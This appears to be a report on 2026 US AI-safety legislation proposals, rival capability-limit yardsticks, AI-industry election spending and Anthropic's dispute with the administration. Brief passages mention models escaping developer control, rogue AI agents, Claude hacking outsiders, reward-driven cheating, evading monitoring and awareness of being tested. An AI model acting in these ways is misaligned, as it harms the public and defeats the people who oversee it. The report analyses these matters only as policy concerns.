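By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules and complained that AI moves far faster than legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted Congress to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI and make testing mandatory. The Decoder noted that he took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model because aircraft must pass technical inspections before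 they carry passengers.

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published with the essay, turned this into a detailed proposal. One part set out duties for developers, and the other called for investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and other threats. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the duties would cover only those developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test matters because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could be as dangerous as one with customers.

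Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and that states should keep full authority to legislate until then. Mowshowitz found the developers' duties unambitious but acceptable. In *AI #173* he added that the proposals already seemed "quaint" a week later, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic had wanted the government to be able to block AI models, but the department acted without the law or procedure the company had proposed.

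### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework.

Large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators, registered with the department, would regularly examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

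Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, traces these figures to California's AI laws. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that makes those dangers worse. Mother Jones pointed out that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count, however large.

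Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. It would have to show that the danger was imminent and explain why no milder measure would work. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public.

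That instruction could matter a great deal for a company of Anthropic's size. Its revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If it took a model that brought in a fifth of that off the market, it would lose about $1.1 billion in sales each month, more than the draft's damage threshold for a catastrophe. A judge who took the instruction literally could find that preventing a disaster near that threshold cost more than the disaster itself.

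The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would not affect state laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, or general liability law.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Mowshowitz dates the FRONTIER Act to June and most others date it to July; according to Hashim, the two representatives circulated a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override much the same state laws. But only the FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators, let the commerce secretary restrict a model by emergency order, and give officials broad power to write further rules.

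### Critics and a partial defender

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he was "viscerally angry" at several points while reading the bill. He objected most to a combination of two provisions. One appeared to stop states from suspending a model to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe, a power that state courts have under general law. The other made the remaining federal power very hard to use. He concluded that it would probably be harder to block a dangerous model under the bill than under existing law, and that passing it would leave people less protected from catastrophe.

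Mowshowitz collected other reactions. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nate Soares, who has long argued for a halt to advanced AI, agreed with Calvin about the courts. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the bill was weaker than Anthropic's June framework, and in places weaker than existing state law on internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the risks it covered. He argued that it should therefore contain no preemption under the condition Anthropic set in June. He also asked how anyone could have watched that summer's incidents with rogue AI agents and still think a June proposal was enough.

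Hashim thought the draft bill was indefensibly rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, and the bill would have displaced the state laws that might have filled the gap. Only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules, even though Clark had recently said that AI systems might be fully improving themselves by the following year.

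Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had a more mixed view. He called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than any other frontier laboratory had. He liked the provisions that kept evaluators in place continuously and gave them better access to information, though he thought the access clause might conflict with constitutional limits on searches. But political support for safety had grown since July, so he expected new bills to go further than the FRONTIER Act.

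Bullock later added that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This objection could undermine the whole scheme. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict evaluator finds a serious problem in one model out of five and a lax one in one out of fifty. Each finding delays a product, so a developer that chooses its own evaluator has a strong reason to hire the lax one, even if both charge the same fee. Anthropic might still choose the strict one, but its draft would also have governed rivals that it does not trust to do the same.

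Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, welcomed the access for evaluators and the move from voluntary promises to legal duties. It mainly objected that developers would write their own safety criteria and could relax them.

### Cimino's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said that policymakers had asked to see the June framework written as legislation, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices. He said the draft left out newer ideas such as pacing because the company was still working out how to turn them into law.

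He said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted federal law to preempt state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and even then only narrowly. He compared this with nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal rules already displace state ones. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. He admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model.

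He defended the court order as a balance. Anthropic wanted judges to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. The company had copied the 50-death and $1 billion thresholds from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz answered that the workplace comparison counts against the draft. A judge can grant an emergency order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer, even though the danger there is ordinary. Losing control of an AI system, he argued, could be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. He also noted that the government's only information from inside a laboratory would probably come from an evaluator the laboratory had picked.

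He accepted that a draft bill is an opening request and not a company's ideal law, but he objected partly for that reason, because opening requests anchor later negotiations. Industry cover can then make stronger regulation harder to pass. Once Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, has asked for a weak law, a legislator who proposes a stronger one has to explain why even Anthropic did not want it.

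### Self-interest or fear of the executive

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government failing to enforce them against everyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper likewise concluded that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it "at the drop of a hat". It had reason to be afraid, because the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

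That history would explain much of the draft. The June framework let a government agency block models, while the October draft required the agency to persuade a judge first. Bullock observed that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on emergency shutdowns and rule-making, the two powers a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. He thought someone who took safety seriously might reasonably want to limit both.

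Fear of the White House does not explain why the draft barred states from taking Anthropic's models off the market, because no state had done so. Cimino says preemption was needed to win votes. This is plausible in a Republican-controlled Congress, but a company that disliked preemption could have left it out of the first draft and made its opponents bargain for it.

It is also unclear how well the draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. Reuters, carried by CNA, reported that it prohibited any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Exame reported that it preserved the government's powers under other laws, and Cimino said those included export controls, which the administration had used in June. If he is right, the draft left the most threatening power in place, and fear of the executive explains less than both its critics and sympathisers assumed.

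Commercial motives could explain all the provisions, partly because they could explain almost any provision that limits regulation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it circulated the draft, and investors would have valued a law that made its products hard to suspend. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Calvin also pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders came from misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter. Of the channels that Wei and colleagues' experts described, the letter is closest to control of information and the draft to agenda-setting.

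Most likely, fear of the executive explains the court order and the missing rule-making power, while business interests or legislative bargaining explain the preemption. The effect on safety would be the same whatever the motive. A law written to restrain one hostile administration would also restrain every later one, and it would protect the most careless developer as well as Anthropic.

### Amodei's five rules

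On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access.
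4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The law would tie the pace of AI progress to progress on safety.

The government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" for this, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but did not repeat the draft's requirement for a court order. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on the last two points.

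| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Licensed evaluators | Registered evaluators, who certify themselves | Agencies, or evaluators they license |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's request | The government, by a set administrative process |
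| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced, with no state power to suspend models | Free to go further in most areas |

Amodei moved towards the critics on every point. Some of the change may already have been planned, since he had proposed embedded evaluators and pacing in September and Cimino had said the company was still turning those ideas into policy. But Cimino had promised only to reword the preemption clause and keep talking about the rest, so it is reasonable to attribute part of the shift to the public criticism. However, publishing a principle is easier than writing the clause that carries it out. The October draft came from a framework whose stated principles were stronger than its text, and the same could happen again.

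Mowshowitz worries about enforcement even if the principles survive. He thinks a determined company could probably game any requirements for a risk report, and that evaluators have not received quite the access the companies promised them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the fourth rule. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the leading developer kept it up throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would have an effect of only two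 or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait, the least publicised of Anthropic's voluntary measures, may delay automation more than the postponement, which made headlines.

Amodei and Lifland disagree on the fifth rule. Amodei considered either capping the computing power that companies use for AI research or blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows companies down. Lifland prefers the cap because he doesn't think anyone can yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough. Amodei's reason is respectable, but it leads to the rule that suits his company better. A cap would be very expensive for a company with Anthropic's enormous computing commitments,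 while thresholds would let a developer with a good safety case keep going.

### Rival yardsticks

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI system if it became too intelligent for them to understand. They therefore proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

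The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the one that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

Lower perplexity is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. With natural logarithms, this means they typically gave the right token a probability of 37 and 40 per cent respectively. A model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, at around 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be. The case for using perplexity as an early warning is that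 abilities nobody thought to test for have repeatedly appeared as it fell.

He also listed its weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures behind his main objection, which compare OpenAI's published losses (another term for log-perplexity) with scores on Anthropic's internal capability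 index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite almost identical losses. Reinforcement learning explains the difference, because it can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss alone would push developers to rely on reinforcement learning even more, and that badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. Companies could also game the measure.

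He would instead combine measures including capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, embedded evaluators, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

Each proposal resembles what its author's company already does. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify its published scores because they come from its own internal code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz works out from the data that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, where a limit on perplexity would not have affected it. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, is trying out a waiting period, and plans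 to start a large pretraining run in January. Kaplan's reply also included results in which Anthropic's larger models scored as slightly better aligned than its smaller ones. That finding favors a company that wants to train larger models, though Kaplan warned that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates it.

OpenAI's pretraining has improved steeply in 2026, so a limit on perplexity might well stop OpenAI first. Publishing the curve also helped its competitors. Kaplan's strongest argument does not depend on trusting Anthropic, because the losses are OpenAI's own, Pachocki had conceded the point about step-by-step reasoning, and anyone who used the three OpenAI models can judge whether o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5. People at other companies had similar doubts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief did not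 consider the laboratories' scores directly comparable.

Nobody can tell which company a limit on loss would stop first until the companies measure their models on the same text. Developers could agree on a limit before they find out, to show that they aren't choosing a measure because it favors them. They could also use both measures and stop at whichever limit a model reached first, a rule that would have stopped both o3 and GPT-4.5.

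The larger difference is over who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among laboratories and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan names no first limit, verifier or penalty. Altman had said in September that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but that companies need not wait for one, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Acting without a law is faster, but Amodei replies that one company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, so he wants a law. On this question Anthropic is asking for the arrangement that would bind it more tightly, and its support for binding law will be more credible if the next bill it circulates matches the November principles.

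Any number that legislators choose can also go out of date. Under SB 53, a model is a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that, and many took far fewer. If he counts operations as the law does, the law's specific duties for new frontier models would not apply to most of Anthropic's releases little more than a year after the company endorsed the bill. Anthropic could not easily have planned this in 2025, and a company that wanted to use the threshold to avoid those duties would have had no reason to disclose this.

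## Election spending by AI companies and their staff

The Congress that will choose between these proposals was elected in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a new and large source of money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs concerned with AI had spent $72.3 million on candidates by 6 November. Much of the money came from investors, executives and employees rather than from companies, and some passed through non-profits that do not have to name their donors. Voters and reporters often misunderstood who was paying for what.

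### The industry's money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours lighter regulation, launched in August 2025. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles federal filings, shows that by the end of March Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each to the network. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million between them.

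OpenAI does not appear among the main donors, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz before the launch and had advised Brockman on his political spending. Brockman described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission.

OpenAI itself funded a California campaign on AI and child safety. In January 2026, it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot proposals on the subject. Other groups objected that the joint version would shield AI companies from liability, so the sponsors put it on hold and turned to the state legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a new committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to support that effort, and in April was still the committee's only funder. Some child-safety groups that the coalition had approached said they had not known how involved OpenAI was, and at least two withdrew. The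 coalition's stated aims were fairly uncontroversial, so the groups seem to have objected more to OpenAI's hidden role than to the policy.

Meta was more open about its role. According to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), it set up its own bipartisan super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) put spending linked to Meta at $1.9 million by 22 June, compared with $26.3 million for Leading the Future and $18.9 million for its main opponent, Public First.

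### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic's two gifts of $20 million went to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. When Anthropic announced the February gift, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It did not say whether the money could pay for election advertising, but most reporters assumed it could.

Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported in April, citing a company spokesperson, that Anthropic had barred the recipient from using the gift to influence federal elections. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether it had complied with the law that forbids government contractors from making political contributions. That suggests a legal reason for the restriction, though Anthropic said only that the gift was for educating the public and promoting responsible AI.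 In July Anthropic said the ban also covered state and local races.

Educating the public about an issue can be hard to distinguish from campaigning for a candidate. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, it would not necessarily count as political activity under tax law.

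A restricted gift can also affect elections indirectly. People usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s campaigning as just under half of the group's spending. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors, so it can spend just under $30 million on elections. If a company adds $20 million for education only, the group's budget rises to $80 million and its limit to just under $40 million. None of the company's money goes to a campaign, but the group can now spend up to $10 million more of the other donors' money on elections. Each restricted dollar raises the limit by 50 cents, but this matters only if the group would otherwise have reached its limit.

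Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened at Public First Action. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the non-profit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, between April and June. If the non-profit kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. This is awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency, though Leading the Future also has a non-profit of the same kind.

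The misunderstanding continued after it had been corrected. In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* called Public First Action a super PAC and said that half of its $80 million had come from Anthropic. But according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had announced that total on 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Adding Anthropic's July gift brings the total to at least $100 million and the company's share to at most 40 per cent.

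### What executives and staff gave

In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, the network's bipartisan super PAC. The super PAC can spend the money on campaigns for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

News reports gave different totals for staff donations, mainly because some included Amodei and some combined several companies. The super PAC's federal filing, Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), gives the definitive figures for April to June. Amodei gave $1 million, five other Anthropic employees gave $2,154,900 in total, a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. People at Anthropic supplied more than 92 per cent of the money the committee raised that quarter. Nearly all of the five employees' money arrived between 8 and 11 June,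 about two weeks before Alex Bores's primary in New York. During the quarter, the committee transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was paying for advertisements to support Bores.

Transformer's tracker counts $5.29 million in political gifts from Anthropic staff by October, including about $780,000 given directly to seven candidates, all Democrats. The tracker covers only recipients with some connection to AI, so it could miss gifts to Republicans with no such connection. Staff also gave $105,000 to Public First's Republican arm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, gave $7,000 to each of four Democrats. His gifts are lawful and quite ordinary, but they are public, and a Republican who wanted to dismiss his warnings could cite them.

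Anthropic's official committee divides its donations far more evenly between the parties. AnthroPAC, which the company formed on 3 April, may give directly to candidates but can raise only voluntary contributions from employees, up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It had raised $403,937 by mid-October. The gifts listed in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) total $104,000 for Republican candidates and $94,250 for Democrats. AnthroPAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns.

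| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the money may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million by March | Support or oppose candidates |
| The Brockmans | Leading the Future | $25 million | Support or oppose candidates |
| OpenAI | Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | $10 million pledged | Promote child-safety rules for AI |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Public education and policy work, but not elections |
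| Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Support or oppose candidates |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.15 million, April to June | Support or oppose candidates |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC | $403,937 by October | Give directly to candidates and parties |

### Whose name is on the cheque

A company signals its support most clearly by giving in its own name, because politicians know who is backing them. Other donors may follow. But the company has to answer for whatever the recipient does, including attack advertisements it never saw.

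Giving through an executive distances the company somewhat from the campaign and avoids the need for corporate approval. The distance is mostly legal, because the public associates a chief executive or president with the company. Brockman's colleagues made the same connection, and so many OpenAI employees objected after Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores that he backed out of a planned second $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

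A restricted grant lets a company support a cause without backing candidates, but the restriction protects the company's reputation only if people know about it. In the experiment on *Nature*, Trump supporters lost trust in the journal after reading that it had endorsed Biden. Readers of February's headlines could likewise have lost trust in Anthropic because they believed it had funded candidates, when it had forbidden its grant to be used that way.

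Transformer wrote that the ambiguity had probably helped Public First by making it look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future and by attracting other donors. Anthropic's fast growth also led people to expect many millions more. A legislator who sponsors a safety bill risks facing several million dollars in attack advertisements, and will worry less if a rich company seems ready to pay for a reply. The apparent threat of spending could also deter opponents, even if the company never paid for a campaign advertisement.

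There is no evidence that Anthropic planned this, but it left a false account of its own spending uncorrected for two months while asking the public to trust its reports about models that few outsiders can examine. One sentence in the February announcement would have prevented the problem. It would also have reduced deterrence somewhat, but that would have been worth accepting because the company's warnings matter more than its donations.

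Anthropic now plans to work with candidates more directly. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the company was hiring someone to build a programme for the 2028 presidential race. The programme's team would offer education on AI policy to candidates of both parties "on equal terms" and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. It would also help set the company's political strategy and run its political funding. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, said he had not seen a company engage with presidential campaigns so formally, and saw the effort as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, described it as a way to get to know whoever would be in the White House in 2029.

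Giving both parties equal access should help Anthropic avoid looking partisan. Having one team handle both teaching and political funding is less wise, because candidates briefed on AI risks by the people who manage the company's political money may wonder whether they would be rewarded for agreeing.

### Alex Bores's primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI transparency law. Leading the Future accepted the law after the governor had it weakened, but still opposed Bores, who had fought for a stronger version.

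Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes Leading the Future's strategy as an imitation of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other politicians took note. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, the only candidate it had opposed. Its advertisements criticised him for accepting help from rival super PACs and for having worked at the defence contractor Palantir, although a co-founder of Palantir was among Leading the Future's own donors.

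Super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Over $13 million came from Jobs and Democracy, $3.3 million from a group funded by a cryptocurrency executive, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers. Anthropic staff had given DREAM NYC $790,000. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

Lasher had advantages besides the $8 million, so his win does not show that it had more effect than the $19 million. The retiring congressman and the governor both endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, Bores had a 10 per cent chance when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and a 31 per cent chance the day before the vote. He trailed by nine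 points in an independent poll in April, and the gap was four points or less in polls in May.

Bores's position therefore improved during the attack. Some observers think the attack helped him by turning a local primary into a national story and bringing in donors, but he might have done even better without it. To have decided the result, the advertisements would have needed to move about two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher, after counting any sympathy they won him. That is plausible in a close race, but nobody has measured it. The effect of the $19 million is just as hard to assess, since much of the money arrived late.

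Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other politicians, but the attack seems to have backfired in that respect. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June and attributed the surge to anger at such spending. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Some legislators may still have quietly decided not to sponsor an AI bill, but we could not learn this from election results.

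### What the November results can show

Both networks became cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records up to late October. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

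Both sides claimed success. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won seats, with two of its races still uncalled, and that ten of Public First's 17 had won. These results are weak evidence of the spending's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that 40 of the 48 candidates had a 98 per cent chance of winning before anyone spent a dollar, and the other eight had an even chance. On average, 43 of them would have won with no help at all. What matters is

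effect of the money = actual wins − wins expected without it

and a group can raise its number of wins, without raising the effect, just by picking favourites. A better test would compare the candidates with similar ones whom the networks ignored, in equally close districts.

Leading the Future did badly in the competitive races. It and a new affiliate spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two Republican House candidates whom the network had supported with over $500,000 each, in North Carolina and Montana, also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

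But Democrats did well across the country, so these Republicans might have lost whatever anyone spent. The winners might also have won regardless of spending. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with help from Public First. All 11 candidates targeted by two smaller groups critical of the industry lost, by Gage's count. Sherrod Brown, the senator whom the cryptocurrency industry had made an example of, won an Ohio Senate seat while campaigning on unease about data centres.

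Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #85* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named issues such as corruption and the cost of living. Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence of opinion because the question was directly on the ballot. According to Gage, the industry lost 40 of 41 of these votes.

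By Gage's count, super PACs that supported AI safety or criticized the industry spent $44.4 million on candidates, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side. Anthropic's allies were not outspent despite the restriction on its gift, although Transformer had warned in April that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money.

Electing a candidate doesn't guarantee their support, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. But the network may only need to delay regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Access to a few members of Congress could therefore be enough to block or weaken a bill.

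### Do the parties' voters disagree?

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree on whether AI needs rules. A Pew survey in 2025 found that about half of each party were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only about 10 per cent of each were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, a share that would be hard to reach without many Republicans. In NBC's exit poll on election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

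Both networks also supported candidates from both parties. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary, while Public First spent about $857,000 on his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Both networks backed Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. Sledge's figures show that by late October Leading the Future had spent about $9 million supporting Democrats and $10 million supporting Republicans, not counting what it spent against Bores. Public First had spent about $6.5 million supporting eight Republicans and over $13 million on Bores, so one primary made its overall spending appear to favor Democrats.

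Politicians are beginning to divide over AI, although their voters have not. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats won by running against technology billionaires who had mostly funded Republicans. Bores had already called Leading the Future's donors "the very people who are fueling Donald Trump" in his concession speech. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, predicted a flood of subpoenas for technology executives. Republican strategists conceded that their party's message about beating China had not worked, which gives some Republicans a reason to move towards regulation.

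Voters are less divided by party over Anthropic's policies than the company's opponents suggest. But its employees' donations lean heavily towards one party, and a safety law would need votes from both parties to pass Congress.

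## The dispute with the Trump administration and what it cost

Anthropic's worst political setbacks in 2026 came from the executive branch rather than from voters. In February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a risk to its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Judges have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing a critic or dropping an unreliable supplier.

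### How a government can make a company pay

A government can put pressure on a company without passing a new law. It can cancel its own contracts with the company and make the company's other customers choose between the two. It controls technology exports. It can open an investigation or threaten one, as Trump did when he warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate. Investors who value an administration's goodwill may also stay away without anyone asking them to.

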